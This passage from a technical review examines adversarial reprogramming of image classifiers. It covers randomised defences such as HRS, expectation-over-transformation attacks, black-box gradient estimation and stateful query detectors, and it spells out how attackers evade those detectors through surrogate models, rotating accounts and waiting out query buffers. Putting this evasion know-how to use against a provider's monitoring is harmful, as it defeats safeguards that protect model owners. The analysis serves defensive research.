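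The attacker could also have used a larger kernel. Moving from 2×2 to 3×3 helped considerably on the undefended network, and a 5×5 kernel would give the layer still more weights to train with very little extra computation. The fixed label mapping also limited the attack, although a more elaborate mapping would have far fewer classes to use on a network with ten than on one with 1,000.

The result also comes from one small network and one pair of tasks. A large ImageNet model has many more features for a program to exploit and a much larger input to hold it. It isn't clear whether separately trained copies of such a model would differ enough to stop one program from working on all of them, and training 30 copies to find out would take a lot of compute.

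Zheng and colleagues object that HRS was tested only against white-box attackers, a scenario they do not consider realistic. The objection is especially strong for HRS because anyone who can download the defended model can remove the switcher and keep a single path, which is an ordinary network about as accurate as the original. HRS can therefore protect only a model that the provider runs on its own computers, where an attacker usually has only black-box access.

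The white-box result is still useful, because exact gradients normally make reprogramming easier. A black-box attacker has to estimate a gradient by comparing the outputs for slightly different inputs. If the active path changes between two queries, part of the difference comes from the switch, and the estimate becomes less reliable. HRS might therefore do better against black-box attackers than it did in the test. But this is a prediction from how HRS works, and Zheng and colleagues' black-box experiments concerned a different defence, which looks for suspicious patterns in a customer's queries.

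### Related designs and replications

Other randomised defences share the basic idea of HRS, but their designers tested them only on misclassification. One of them, Block Switching, keeps a single upper part for all channels, so only the lower layers change from run to run. If the lower layers provide most of the useful variety, Block Switching might resist reprogramming nearly as well as HRS with less memory and training. Comparing the two with the same number of lower channels would test this.

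Wang's thesis also introduces adversarially trained model switching (AdvMS), which combines randomness with adversarial training. The developer trains several complete networks on attacked images, each from different starting weights, and the defence picks one at random for every input. Wang combines the two methods because they have different drawbacks. Stronger adversarial training lowers clean accuracy, while adding networks mainly takes more memory. Against misclassification, the combination beat either method alone, with a large gain from the second network and smaller gains from further ones.

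AdvMS is a plausible defence against reprogramming too. Li and colleagues' prompts worked much less well on adversarially trained networks, and an attacker facing AdvMS would need one program that works on several such networks at once. The combined protection might be less than the sum of the two effects, though, because adversarial training may make the networks rely on more similar features, so that a program for one would also work on the others.

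No one appears to have published a replication of the 2019 reprogramming test or a test of a later randomised design against reprogramming. Repeating the original experiment would take little effort, because Wang's code includes a script for it that prints reprogramming accuracy on both training and test digits, and in 2021 Wang shared two trained HRS networks for CIFAR-10. Running the attack for several hundred epochs with larger kernels would show whether the attacker's accuracy against the defence stays low or gradually rises to the 95% reached without it.

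## Would a randomised defence survive an attacker who plans for the randomness?

HRS did best of the stochastic defences in Wang and colleagues' reprogramming test, but an adaptive attacker would plan for the network changing from run to run. The standard method is expectation over transformation (EOT), which averages the input gradient over many random draws. EOT has defeated several randomised defences against misclassification. Reprogramming is unusual because ordinary training of the program already does much of this averaging.

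### How averaging removes noise

Athalye, Carlini and Wagner (2018), in *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security*, used EOT against defences that randomise either the network or its input. In the case of reprogramming, let L_r(W) be the loss of the program W on the version of the network that comes from the random draw r. The attacker wants to lower the average loss, and the method rests on the identity

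gradient of [ average over r of L_r(W) ] = average over r of [ gradient of L_r(W) ]

The attacker usually can't run every possible version, so at each step they run the network k times and use the mean of the k gradients:

g = (g₁ + g₂ + … + g_k) / k

Suppose the average loss has a slope of 0.2 with respect to one value of the program, and the slopes from single draws are normally distributed around 0.2 with a standard deviation of 1. The slope from a single draw then has the right sign 58% of the time, little better than chance. The mean of 10 draws has a standard deviation of about 0.32 and the right sign 74% of the time. The mean of 100 draws has the right sign 98% of the time.

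Averaging the gradient over ten random draws at each step was enough to defeat SAP, one of the noise-based defences in Wang's comparison. Its designers had tested it only with single-step attacks. Athalye and colleagues first fixed a numerical fault that made the gradients explode. Their averaged attack then cut the accuracy of a CIFAR-10 network to 0%, with changes of up to 0.031 to each pixel value on a scale from 0 to 1. Accuracy stayed below 10% even when they counted an attack as successful only if the network got the image wrong ten times out of ten.

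Another defence in the same study resized each image at random and placed it at a random position in a slightly larger frame. The sizes its designers used allowed 12,528 combinations of size and position, about 14 times the number of paths in the largest HRS network. The designers had tested attacks prepared against a small, fixed set of combinations, which left the classifier with 32.8% accuracy, and they thought an attack on a much larger set "computationally impossible". Athalye and colleagues reduced the accuracy to zero by drawing new combinations throughout their search for an altered image that would fool the classifier. The classifier used the same weights for all 12,528 combinations, so a single altered image could fool it on every one.

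### When averaging finds nothing useful

Averaging helps an attacker only if a single program can work well across the networks. Suppose a program has one value, p, and the defence switches between network A, where the loss is (p − 1)², and network B, where it is (p + 1)². The average loss is p² + 1, which is lowest at p = 0. EOT will find that point, but the loss there is still 1 on both networks. Separate programs could reduce it to 0 on each. More draws would make the gradient estimate more accurate, but they would not improve the result, because the two networks need different values of p.

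HRS trains its channels separately to create this kind of conflict. But good performance against EOT doesn't prove that the channels conflict in this way, because the average can also mislead the attacker. In the example, p = 1 is perfect for network A and bad for network B, so it would work about half the time. An attacker who follows the average gradient moves away from p = 1 towards p = 0, which may work on neither network.

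Dbouk and Shanbhag (2022), in *Adversarial Vulnerability of Randomized Ensembles*, studied this problem in defences that choose one of several classifiers at random for each input. They showed that the usual adaptive form of projected gradient descent can make such defences look safer than they are, and they designed a stronger attack. One defence with two networks had appeared about 15 percentage points more robust than ordinary adversarial training, but it was less robust under the new attack. HRS also chooses at random among networks, although its paths share channels, so an attack of this type would be a more demanding test of it than EOT.

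### Training a program already averages

An attacker who trains a program takes thousands of small steps. If each step uses a new random draw, then k steps of size η change the program by

−η(g₁ + g₂ + … + g_k)

If the attacker computes k gradients at the same point, a single EOT step of size kη using their mean changes the program by exactly as much as k steps of size η using one gradient each. In ordinary training the program moves a little between draws, so the results differ, but the difference is small when the steps are small.

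Misclassification attacks benefit less from this, partly because they are shorter and partly because projected gradient descent often uses only the sign of each gradient value. A small, misleading value then counts as much as a large, helpful one, so the errors cancel less well. This is why EOT can greatly strengthen a misclassification attack but adds much less to reprogramming.

The reported result for HRS depends on whether the attacker in that test trained on new paths. Wang describes the active channel in the public code as "ever-switching" and lists no setting to fix it in the reprogramming test. The code has an EOT option only for misclassification, with ten gradients per step by default. The reprogramming attacker therefore probably trained on a new path at each step, without explicit averaging.

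If so, that attacker had many chances to average out the noise. With batches of 100 digits, 50 passes through the MNIST training set take 30,000 steps, or about 33 for each of the 900 paths and 1,000 for each of the 30 lower channels. Noise alone should largely cancel over that many steps, so the reported drop in accuracy is better evidence that the paths conflict than a test with a short misclassification attack would be. It would be much weaker evidence if the code had kept one path throughout training, because the attacker would then have prepared for one network and faced hundreds of others.

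This also means that averaging more gradient samples per step is nearly the same experiment as training for longer. Averaging ten gradients per step for 50 epochs takes about as much computation as training for 500 epochs with one. Athalye and colleagues reject any limit on an attacker's computation, because they think a defence that only slows the attack adds no robustness. That standard is too strict for reprogramming, where the attacker may only want cheap computation. But even a tenfold increase in training would be a modest obstacle on a network this small.

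### The adaptive tests of HRS

Wang and colleagues tested HRS against adaptive attackers, but only for misclassification. One attacker used EOT with ten samples at each step, and another fixed the random choices while preparing the attack. On CIFAR-10, with changes of up to 8/255 per pixel value, projected gradient descent succeeded against HRS 51.1% of the time, and CW-PGD, the same kind of search with a different loss, succeeded 54.5% of the time. Both attacks succeeded every time against the other stochastic defences.

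HRS was clearly the strongest of the group, but an attack that works half the time is still a serious problem for a classifier. These percentages can't be converted into reprogramming accuracy. Reprogramming is easier in that the attacker can make large changes, but harder in that one program must work on every digit, and nobody has measured which matters more for HRS.

### How other random defences have fared

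In *On the Limitations of Stochastic Pre-processing Defenses* (2022), Gao, Shumailov and colleagues found that most defences that randomly transform the input have too little randomness to withstand even ordinary projected gradient descent, without averaging over the transformations. They also described a trade-off between robustness and invariance. To stay accurate on ordinary images, a model has to give the same answer under every random transformation, but the less the transformations affect its answers, the less they disrupt an attack.

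A version of this trade-off applies to HRS, because all its paths must agree on photographs. It may be less severe for reprogramming, because a digit covered by an adversarial program looks nothing like a photograph, and there is no particular reason to expect the paths to agree on it. In slides about the 2022 work, Gao suggests building random defences around problems whose solutions don't transfer from one to another, for example by using models that differ as much as possible. HRS has a similar aim but relies on random starting weights to make its channels differ.

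Developers could instead train for those differences. In a second paper, *On the Robustness of Randomized Ensembles to Adversarial Perturbations* (2023), Dbouk and Shanbhag worked out when choosing randomly among classifiers helps. They also designed BARRE, a method for training such ensembles, and report that it defends well against strong misclassification attacks. So the idea behind HRS could still work, but simply adding randomness to an existing defence is unlikely to help. *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses* (2020) concludes that defences "rarely benefit" from randomness unless it has a principled role in the design.

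Researchers now usually have to show that a new random defence doesn't work merely by spoiling the gradient, as *Attacking Adversarial Defences by Smoothing the Loss Landscape* (2022) explains. They often rely on five warning signs that Athalye and colleagues listed, one of which is that an attack with no limit on its size fails to reach 100% success. Popovic, Paudel and colleagues (2022), in *Gradient Obfuscation Checklist Test Gives a False Sense of Security*, object that a defence can avoid all five signs and still owe its success to spoiled gradients. That sign is even less useful for reprogramming, where an attack with no size limit may fall well short of 100% even on an undefended network.

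Carlini, Rando and colleagues (2025), in *AutoAdvExBench*, count more than thirty peer-reviewed defences against misclassification that later analysis showed to be ineffective. They also collected the code of 46 defence papers and had language models try to break the defences. The collection includes SAP and a defence that applies many random image transformations, but not HRS. The best model broke 11 of 51 implementations, and none of the models broke any of the 16 written for the first version of TensorFlow, a machine-learning library. Wang also wrote the HRS code for that version. That would protect HRS only weakly, because the models' failures came mostly from outdated software commands, and language models have improved a lot since that test.

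### Attackers who can only send queries

Randomness is a bigger obstacle for a black-box attacker, who must estimate gradients from pairs of queries. Suppose a small change to the input alters the loss by 0.01, but switching paths between the two queries typically alters it by 0.5. The attacker would have to average about 2,500 such pairs to make the error as small as the effect. In Zhang and colleagues' experiments, established black-box methods used hundreds of millions of queries even without a random defence, so averaging over even ten repeats of each query would take billions.

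Tests on misclassification partly support this. Ali, Azad and colleagues (2025), in *Random transformations to improve mitigation of query-based black-box attacks*, attacked adversarially trained networks that added random noise, cropping or rotation to each input. The table shows the accuracy of one such network on CIFAR-10 under an attack that averaged 50 outputs at each step and could use 500,000 queries per image. The middle column gives the defended network's accuracy when it processed each image once, and the last column gives its accuracy when it combined the results of many random passes.

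| Random change to the input | Accuracy with one pass (%) | Accuracy with many passes (%) |
|---|---|---|
| None | 36.1 | 36.1 |
| Noise | 37.4 | 46.1 |
| Cropping and resizing | 26.4 | 48.4 |
| Rotation | 39.0 | 49.8 |

With a single pass, noise and rotation barely helped, and cropping was worse than no random change. Most of the benefit came from combining the answers from several passes. A single randomised pass helped more on ImageNet, where it raised accuracy under attack from 10.5% to between 17% and 26%, but that test used only 200 images and the attacker averaged only ten outputs. Ali and colleagues conclude that noise is much weaker against an attacker who averages 50 outputs than against one who averages ten, but their evidence is limited because they used different networks for the two attacks.

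### A larger input layer

A larger kernel in the input layer would give the attacker more ways to find a program that works on all the paths. If the kernel covered the entire digit, the layer would have about 2.4 million weights, nearly 200 times as many as with the 2×2 kernel in the HRS test.

Such a test can reveal only so much. A linear classifier can recognise most MNIST digits, so a large enough layer could do most of the classification itself and send the network a different, easily recognised pattern for each digit. No defence could stop this without harming ordinary use, because every path has to recognise some images of each of its original classes. But the attacker would then gain little from the target model. Researchers who enlarge the layer should therefore also measure how accurately it classifies digits without the network, and count only the additional accuracy as successful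 reprogramming.

### A vote over repeated queries

An attacker can also deal with the randomness once the program is in use, by submitting each digit several times and taking the most common answer. Suppose the program gives the right digit on 40% of runs and its errors are spread evenly over the other nine digits. If the runs are independent, a vote over 25 of them picks the right digit about 98% of the time. A defence that lowers reprogramming accuracy from 95% to 40% could therefore fail against an attacker willing to submit each digit 25 times.

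The vote works only if the errors change from run to run. A program could also score 40% by classifying the same four digits in ten correctly on every path and always getting the other six wrong, in which case repetition wouldn't help. HRS is designed to make its paths behave differently, which makes a good program harder to find but may also make voting over a mediocre program's outputs more effective.

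*Stochastic Security* (2020) makes a related point about misclassification, arguing that a fair test of a random defence has to use its average output over many draws. That average is a fixed function of the input, so an attacker who can make enough queries no longer faces a random network. Lucas, Jagielski and colleagues (2023), in *Randomness in ML Defenses Helps Persistent Attackers and Hinders Evaluators*, go further and advise against randomness in white-box defences whenever developers can avoid it. An altered image that fools a network on only 5% of runs has a 64% chance of fooling it at least once in 20 tries. One success may be enough for a misclassification attacker, but an attacker who reprograms the network to read digits usually needs a majority vote over many runs, because they don't know which answer is right.

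An attacker who plans to vote can also train the program differently. The usual loss is the average of −log Pr_r(h(y) | X) over the draws, which heavily penalises complete failure on any path. For example, a program that gives the right class a probability of 95% on half the paths and 0.1% on the rest has a loss of 3.48, while one that gives it 20% on every path has a loss of 1.61, so training favours the second. If the attacker instead averages the probabilities before taking the logarithm, the losses are 0.74 and 1.61, and training favours the first, which is likely to do much better in a vote.

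Providers who combine many random passes before answering, as Ali and colleagues did, might do the voting for the attacker. Combining the passes protected their networks against misclassification, but it could make a reprogrammed network more reliable. If the provider returns only one random answer per query, the attacker has to send the same digit repeatedly, and the provider might notice the repetition and detect the attack.

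## Can a service spot the queries that build or carry a program?

The defences described so far change the network, but a provider that runs a model on its own computers can instead monitor the incoming queries. It can inspect each image separately or compare it with the customer's earlier images. Zheng and colleagues tested the comparison method against black-box reprogramming in 2022, and it caught an attacking account after 53 to 75 queries on average. How much this hinders the attacker depends on how many queries the program takes to build and how easily the attacker can open new accounts.

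### Inspecting one image at a time

A digit in a frame of coloured noise looks nothing like a photograph, so a provider might hope to reject such images on sight. But Elsayed and colleagues showed that an attacker can make the program much less conspicuous. Using Inception V3 and MNIST digits, they shrank the area that the program covers, and in a separate test limited it to a small percentage of the range of pixel values, which made it nearly invisible. They also hid both the program and the digit in an ordinary photograph:

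P = α tanh( shuffle(X̃) + W ⊙ shuffle(M) )

X = clip( photograph + P )

X̃, W and M are the padded digit, the adjustable values and the mask, as before. The shuffle scrambles the pixels in the same way for every digit, so that no digit is visible. The small number α makes the digit and the program faint, and the clip keeps every pixel value within the permitted range. The finished image looks like the original photograph, but the network still classifies the digit.

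The small program and the hidden one were less accurate than one that used an unrestricted border. Inspection could therefore help even if it caught only conspicuous programs, because it would push attackers towards less accurate ones. Elsayed and colleagues didn't run a detector on their concealed images, so nobody knows how many it would have caught. Zheng and colleagues point out that misclassification attacks, which also rely on faint changes, have proved difficult to detect by checking single queries for unusual content.

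Even when each image with a hidden program looks harmless, a series of them looks suspicious. Elsayed and colleagues used the same photograph for every digit, so a customer who submits a thousand digits this way submits nearly the same image a thousand times. The attacker could switch between photographs, but would then need a program that works on all of them or a separate program for each.

### How an attacker builds a program from queries alone

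A black-box attacker estimates the gradient by trying small changes to the program. Tsai, Chen and Ho (2020), in *Transfer Learning without Knowing*, used this estimate to reprogram models they could only query:

ĝ = (1/q) · Σⱼ b · [ f(W + βUⱼ) − f(W) ] / β · Uⱼ, summed over j = 1, …, q

Here f(W) is the loss with the current program, which the attacker calculates from the scores the service returns. Each Uⱼ is a random direction, a vector of length 1 with one entry for each of the program's values. The attacker moves the program a short distance β in each direction and measures how the loss changes. If β is 0.01 and the loss falls from 2.300 to 2.299, the slope in that direction is −0.1. The attacker multiplies each direction by its slope and averages the results. The factor b, which Tsai and colleagues set to the number of values in the program, compensates for how little of the true gradient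 a single random direction captures.

Each estimate takes q + 1 queries per training image, one with the current program and q with altered versions. The whole search takes

number of steps × images per step × (q + 1)

queries. A larger q gives a better estimate but costs more queries. Tsai and colleagues used values between 25 and 65 for most of their medical tasks.

The altered versions of an image are almost identical. Zheng and colleagues used a step of length 0.1, which typically changes each of the 150,528 colour values in an input to AlexNet, one of their target models, by about 0.00026 on a scale from −1 to 1. Neighbouring brightness levels in an ordinary image file are about 0.008 apart on that scale. A service that accepts only such files would round most of the changes away, so the attacker would probably have to take larger steps. Even then, the service would receive dozens of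 images that look the same to a person.

How well black-box reprogramming works depends on the task. In Zheng and colleagues' experiments, black-box programs were between 0.3 and 5.8 percentage points less accurate than white-box ones, and the gap stayed below 2 points when the attacker had plenty of training images. Zhang and colleagues found a much larger gap with their vision transformer. Tsai and colleagues' black-box method averaged 20.4% accuracy and a later one averaged 34.8% at best, compared with 56.8% for white-box access.

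### Comparing each query with earlier ones

Stateful detection looks for many similar images among the queries a service receives. Chen, Carlini and Wagner designed it for misclassification attacks, which, like reprogramming, involve sending many such images (*Stateful Detection of Black-Box Adversarial Attacks*, 2019). Zheng and colleagues adapted it to reprogramming.

The detector keeps a buffer of each account's earlier queries. When a new image x arrives, a small neural network called a similarity encoder turns it into a code of 256 numbers, G(x). The detector finds the k stored codes closest to the new one and calculates the mean distance to them:

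d̄(x) = (1/k) · Σᵢ ‖G(x) − G(xᵢ)‖, summed over the k nearest stored queries

If this mean is below a threshold ρ, the detector flags the query and the service blocks the account. Otherwise the detector stores the code.

Comparing the codes works better than comparing the images pixel by pixel, because a slight shift or rotation changes many of a picture's pixels but barely changes its content. The codes also take up less space, and the provider doesn't need to keep its customers' pictures.

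Zheng and colleagues trained the encoder on pairs of ImageNet photographs. If D is the distance between the two codes, a pair from the same class adds ½D² to the loss, and a pair from different classes adds ½·max(0, 1 − D)². Training pulls the codes of same-class photographs together and pushes those of different classes at least 1 apart. The encoder judged only about 63% of pairs correctly. This low accuracy hardly matters for nearly identical images, because almost any encoder gives them nearly identical codes, but it may matter for disguised attacks and for honest customers.

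Chen and colleagues trained their encoder to recognise copies by pairing each image with an altered version of itself, such as one that was rotated or brighter. The encoder in the reprogramming test learned to recognise when two images showed the same kind of thing, which is a much broader form of similarity.

Both teams compared each query with its k nearest neighbours, with k set to 50. A smaller k would catch attacks sooner, because the detector can't check a query until it has stored k others. A larger k allows a higher threshold without more false alarms, but Chen and colleagues found little benefit beyond 50. They set the threshold so that the detector would flag 0.1% of ordinary images sent in random order, and Zheng and colleagues used the same rule.

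### What the detection rate measures

Whenever the detector flagged a query, Zheng and colleagues emptied the buffer and let the attack continue, as if the attacker had opened a new account. The number of detections, D, is therefore roughly the number of accounts the attacker loses. Each detection uses up at least k + 1 queries, so Q queries can produce at most about Q/(k + 1) detections. The detection rate σ* compares the actual number with this maximum:

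σ* = (k + 1) · D / Q

In one test, the attacker reprogrammed AlexNet, an early ImageNet network, to grade diabetic retinopathy from photographs of the retina. The attack sent 110,400 queries and triggered 1,810 detections, so σ* = 51 × 1,810 / 110,400 = 83.6%. Accounts lasted 61 queries on average, and the minimum possible was 51.

The detector flagged 1.6% of the queries, not 83.6%, and it could never have flagged more than about 2%. *Blacklight* (2020), which presents a rival detector, criticises Chen and colleagues' method for catching only a small share of an attack's queries and so leaving it open to a persistent attacker with many accounts. The small share matters little if the attacker loses an account with each flag and can't easily replace it, but if new accounts are free, the attack can continue almost undisturbed.

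### Direct attacks and attacks with a surrogate

The attacker can make fewer queries by first preparing the program on a surrogate model. Zheng and colleagues tested this by computing a white-box program on one ImageNet network and then refining it with queries to another. The table shows their results with AlexNet as the target and ResNet-50 as the surrogate.

| New task | Attack | q | Reprogramming accuracy (%) | Queries | Detections | σ* (%) |
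|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Retinopathy | Direct | 45 | 77.5 | 110,400 | 1,810 | 83.6 |
| Retinopathy | Direct | 55 | 79.3 | 134,400 | 2,266 | 86.0 |
| Retinopathy | With surrogate | 5 | 80.0 | 14,400 | 208 | 73.7 |
| Retinopathy | With surrogate | 10 | 80.3 | 26,400 | 452 | 87.3 |
| Skin lesions | Direct | 55 | 79.4 | 43,680 | 805 | 94.0 |
| Skin lesions | Direct | 65 | 79.7 | 51,480 | 980 | 97.1 |
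| Skin lesions | With surrogate | 5 | 78.7 | 4,680 | 78 | 85.0 |
| Skin lesions | With surrogate | 10 | 81.2 | 8,580 | 148 | 88.0 |

The results were similar when the two networks were swapped. Across all the tests, σ* was 83% to 97% for direct attacks and 68% to 89% for attacks with a surrogate. Zheng and colleagues conclude that the defence still works against attacks with a surrogate, but less well.

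These percentages greatly understate the attacker's gain. On the retinopathy task, the surrogate cut detections from 1,810 to 208, so the attacker needed about a ninth as many accounts, although σ* fell by only 10 points. The program was also slightly more accurate. With q = 10, σ* was higher than for the direct attack with q = 45, yet the attacker lost only a quarter as many accounts. The rate measures how quickly the detector catches each account, but the number of accounts lost also depends on the total number of queries, which the surrogate reduces.

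The surrogate in these tests matched the target well because both networks had learned the same 1,000 classes from the same photographs. An attacker who knows little about a commercial model would probably have a worse surrogate. Zheng and colleagues don't report how accurate the prepared program was on the target before any refinement. If it was already close to 80%, the attacker could have skipped the refining queries and lost no accounts while building the program.

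Zheng and colleagues' reprogramming of ResNet-50 with 110,400 queries brought only a modest benefit. It reached 76.6% accuracy, the same as Tsai and colleagues got on a retinopathy set of the same size by retraining a publicly available ResNet-50.

### How many queries does a program need?

The reported query counts don't match the training procedure that Zheng and colleagues describe. They trained each program for ten passes over 3,000 retinopathy images. With q = 45, each image takes 46 queries per pass, so the search should have taken 3,000 × 46 × 10 = 1.38 million queries. The reported figure is 110,400, which is 46 times the number of test images (2,400). Every other count in the table also equals the number of test images times q + 1. For skin lesions, the count is based on 780 test images, although the training set had 7,800.

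Zheng and colleagues may have run the detector on queries made from the test images, as a sample of what an attacker would send, or the search may have been much shorter than they describe. A short search is possible, since Tsai and colleagues' query counts for a Microsoft image-recognition service match a single pass over 930 brain scans. With 10,230 queries, they reached 67.8% accuracy at telling people with autism from people without it.

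The detection rate should be reliable in either case, because it measures how fast the detector reacts to queries of this type. The number of detections is a much less reliable guide to how many accounts an attacker would need. If the detector caught accounts at the same pace throughout a ten-pass search, the direct attack on the retinopathy task would need about 22,600 accounts instead of 1,810, and the surrogate attack about 2,600 instead of 208. The defence would then be much stronger than the published figures suggest. The surrogate attack would still need only about a ninth as many accounts as the direct attack, or even fewer if the refinement needs fewer passes.

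With a newer black-box method, Zhang and colleagues needed about 100 million queries for one collection of flower photographs. At 61 queries per account, such an attack would use up 1.6 million accounts.

### What is the detector recognising?

Zheng and colleagues expected the detector to catch the nearly identical images used to estimate gradients, but their results with q = 5 suggest that it also responds to similarities between different photographs. In those attacks, the service received only six versions of each image at a time, so at least 45 of a query's 50 nearest neighbours had to come from photographs of other eyes. The detector still flagged the attack on AlexNet every 69 queries on average, or after about 12 different photographs. It must have measured these images as similar either because they all carried the same program or because photographs of retinas look alike.

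Attackers who have already finished their program send each new image once, with no altered copies. Zheng and colleagues didn't test the detector on such queries, but the results with q = 5 suggest that it would often flag them too. That would give the provider a second chance to stop an attacker who built the whole program on a surrogate.

Chen and colleagues note that their detector can't catch a misclassification attack prepared entirely elsewhere, because the attacker may need to submit only one finished image. A detector has another chance to catch reprogramming, because the attacker has to send the program again with every new image. In the 2018 attack on Inception V3, the program covered 99% of each image, so any two queries were identical almost everywhere. In Zheng and colleagues' attack on AlexNet, the program was a narrow frame around a larger picture and covered 20% of each image.

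An attacker could make the finished queries less alike by preparing several programs and alternating between them, or by training one program that still works when parts of it change at random. Either would take more effort and might lower reprogramming accuracy, but nobody has measured by how much.

### Honest customers with similar images

If the detector responds mainly to the subject of the pictures, it will also flag honest customers. Zheng and colleagues set the threshold with ImageNet photographs from 1,000 classes in random order, but few real customers send such varied pictures. A birdwatcher sends pictures of birds, and a shop sends pictures of its products against the same white background. *Enhancing Stateful Detection of Adversarial Attacks with Soft-labels' Temporality* (2026) notes that this type of detector may flag stills from a security camera as an attack. *Query Provenance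 Analysis* (2024) warns that honest queries can be unexpectedly similar, and proposes analysing the whole query history instead of comparing individual queries.

A simple check would be to send the detector the same retina photographs without a program. If it flags them as often as the versions with a program, it has learned to recognise pictures of eyes rather than an attack. Detection would be harder for a provider whose model is meant for medical images, because its legitimate queries all look alike and it would need a much stricter threshold.

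Even a customer who sends varied images has a 63% chance of at least one false alarm in 1,000 queries, if false alarms occur independently at a steady rate of 0.1% per query. Blocking an account at the first flag would therefore drive away many of the service's heaviest users. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that a lower false-alarm rate may be necessary in practice.

The provider could instead block an account only after several flags close together. In these tests, an attacker set off a flag about every 60 queries, while a customer with varied images would do so about once in 1,000. Requiring three flags within 300 queries, for example, would spare nearly all such customers but give the attacker perhaps three times as many queries per account. This rule wouldn't help the owner of the security camera, whose flags would also come close together.

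### A limited memory

Zheng and colleagues assumed that the buffer can grow without limit. A real service has to delete old queries at some point, which a patient attacker can exploit. Chen and colleagues worked out what it would take for an attacker to use a single account and never be caught.

If the service keeps queries for t hours, an attack that would otherwise cause d detections takes about d × t hours, because the attacker has to wait for the buffer to empty each time. With t = 100, the retinopathy attack with a surrogate (d = 208) would take nearly two and a half years, and the direct attack (d = 1,810) would take more than 20. If the service instead keeps the last N queries, the attacker can fill the buffer with unrelated images before each detection, for a total of about d × N queries. With N = 10,000, the surrogate attack would need about 2 million queries, compared with 14,400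 without the unrelated images.

These delays shrink quickly if the attacker has more accounts. The detector can't flag anything until an account has stored 50 queries, so 14,400 queries divide into 288 batches that it can't catch. An attacker with 100 accounts could send all of them in just over eight days under the 100-hour rule, without losing any account. The defence therefore depends on how hard the service's rules make it to open accounts.

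A provider can avoid this problem by comparing each query with those of all customers, as *Blacklight* does. According to *Stateful Defenses for Machine Learning Models Are Not Yet Secure* (Feng, Fawaz and colleagues, 2023), Blacklight rounds the pixel values, computes short codes (hashes) from many segments of the image, and keeps 50 of them. Two images that share many hashes count as similar, and the service rejects the later one instead of blocking the account. The designers expected to clear the stored hashes about once a day.

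A memory shared across accounts might work well against reprogramming, because every query carries the same program. Segments that lie entirely within an unchanged border would produce the same hashes each time. But no one appears to have tried *Blacklight* on reprogramming, and an attacker could respond by varying the border. Sharing the memory also increases the risk of false alarms, because unrelated customers may send the same popular picture.

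### Attackers who know about the detector

Zheng and colleagues say the main limitation of their work is that it does not test an adaptive attacker. The evidence on such attackers comes from misclassification attacks, where stateful detection looked strong at first but then failed badly.

Chen and colleagues tried to beat their own detector by disguising the queries. They changed each image's brightness, contrast or position, or passed it through a network trained to alter images without changing how the model classifies them. Their strongest disguised version of a gradient-estimating attack succeeded in 76% of attempts and was detected an average of 97 times per success. They concluded that an attacker could weaken the defence but not defeat it. *Theoretically Principled Trade-off for Stateful Defenses against Query-Based Black-Box Attacks* (2023) notes that *Blacklight* had cut the success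 rate of leading black-box attacks to as low as 0%.

Feng and colleagues then designed attacks that learn from the defence's reactions. Whenever a service rejects a query or blocks an account, it reveals that two images were too similar. The attacker uses early queries to find out roughly how different the images have to be, then makes later queries at least that different. Feng and colleagues tested these attacks on four stateful defences, including Chen and colleagues' detector and *Blacklight*. The success rate against the best defence rose from close to 0% to almost 100% on several datasets. The researchers also tried several changes to the defences, but the attacks kept succeeding.

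Chen and colleagues had considered this leak of information and thought it too small to matter. They kept the encoder secret and calculated that each blocked account would reveal only about 5.6 bits about it, so an attacker would need thousands of accounts to reconstruct it. But the later attacks worked without reconstructing the encoder, because they needed only a rough idea of the permitted distance.

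It is uncertain whether reprogramming attacks could adapt as well, but they have more room to do so in one respect. A misclassification attacker has to search around one image, so the queries will resemble each other. A program has to work on all the training images, so the attacker can spread the queries over many of them and send only a few versions of each. The later black-box method that Zhang and colleagues tested needs just two loss measurements per estimate. A detector that relies on near-copies of the same image would find few of them.

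On the other hand, an attacker who reprograms a model has to keep avoiding detection for as long as they use the program, whereas one who wants a misclassification may need to avoid it only once. Any disguise applied to the queries must also leave the program working. A useful test would apply Feng and colleagues' strategy to Zheng and colleagues' detector and count the accounts lost both while building the program and while using it.

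The later paper *Enhancing Stateful Detection of Adversarial Attacks with Soft-labels' Temporality* reports another successful evasion of *Blacklight* and notes that attackers can still use multiple accounts to get around defences that track each account separately.

The type of output also matters. Chen and colleagues tested only services that return a single label, and they had some evidence that services that return scores are harder to protect. The attacks in Zheng and colleagues' study used scores. Withholding scores would force the attacker to send more queries for each estimate, which would give the detector more queries to examine.

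An attacker can also avoid the repetition. Zhang and colleagues' own method reprograms a local model, so it never sends a program to the service, and it needed only 160 queries for the satellite photographs. A stateful detector with k = 50 could flag at most three of these queries, and it might flag none because they are ordinary, distinct photographs. Nobody has tested the method against a detector. The provider also has no later queries to examine, because the attacker doesn't return to the service once the program is finished.

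## What makes a network hard to reprogram?

Monitoring queries protects a model only while the provider runs it. A network that was hard to reprogram by design would stay protected even on the attacker's own computer. Some networks resist the attack. In *Why Adversarial Reprogramming Works, When It Fails, and How to Tell*, Zheng, Feng and colleagues (2021) tried to reprogram a small network that reads handwritten Chinese digits to read MNIST digits. They expected this to be easy because the two tasks are similar, but the reprogrammed network got only 19.1% of the digits right, compared with about 10% for guessing. They then looked for a property that distinguishes resistant networks from vulnerable ones.

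### How far one program can lower the loss

Their analysis treats the loss as a linear function of the program. Let gᵢ be the input gradient for digit i, with zeros where the digit sits, and let δ be the program. A small program changes the loss for digit i by about δ·gᵢ. Averaged over n digits, the loss is

L(δ) ≈ L(0) + δ·g, where g = (g₁ + … + gₙ) / n

Every value of the program must be between −1 and 1. To lower the loss the most, the attacker picks −1 wherever the entry of g is positive and +1 wherever it is negative. This program, −sign(g), lowers the loss by the sum of the absolute values of g's entries, written ‖g‖₁. For example, if g = (0.3, −0.1, 0.2), the best program is (−1, 1, −1) and the loss falls by 0.6.

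By this formula, an attacker does well when the program has many values, or when the gradients for different digits point in similar directions, which makes their average large. The starting loss L(0) made little difference in practice, though some networks might already sort the digits correctly by luck. Without a program, the networks in the study classified between 2.5% and 14.3% of the new images correctly, and these accuracies were unrelated to how well reprogramming worked.

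The approximation is reliable only for small programs or for networks whose loss is nearly linear. A program that uses the full range of pixel values is not small, so the approximation is more useful for identifying what might matter than for predicting the result of a particular attack.

### Measuring whether the gradients agree

Zheng and colleagues measure agreement with a ratio they call gradient alignment:

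r = ‖g‖₁ / average of ‖gᵢ‖₁

Suppose there are two digits and the program has two values. If the gradients are (1, 0) and (0, 1), each digit depends on a different value, so one program can help both fully. The average gradient is (0.5, 0.5), and its entries add up to 1, the same as for each gradient alone, so r = 1. If the gradients are (1, 0) and (−1, 0), any change that helps one digit harms the other equally, so the average is (0, 0) and r = 0.

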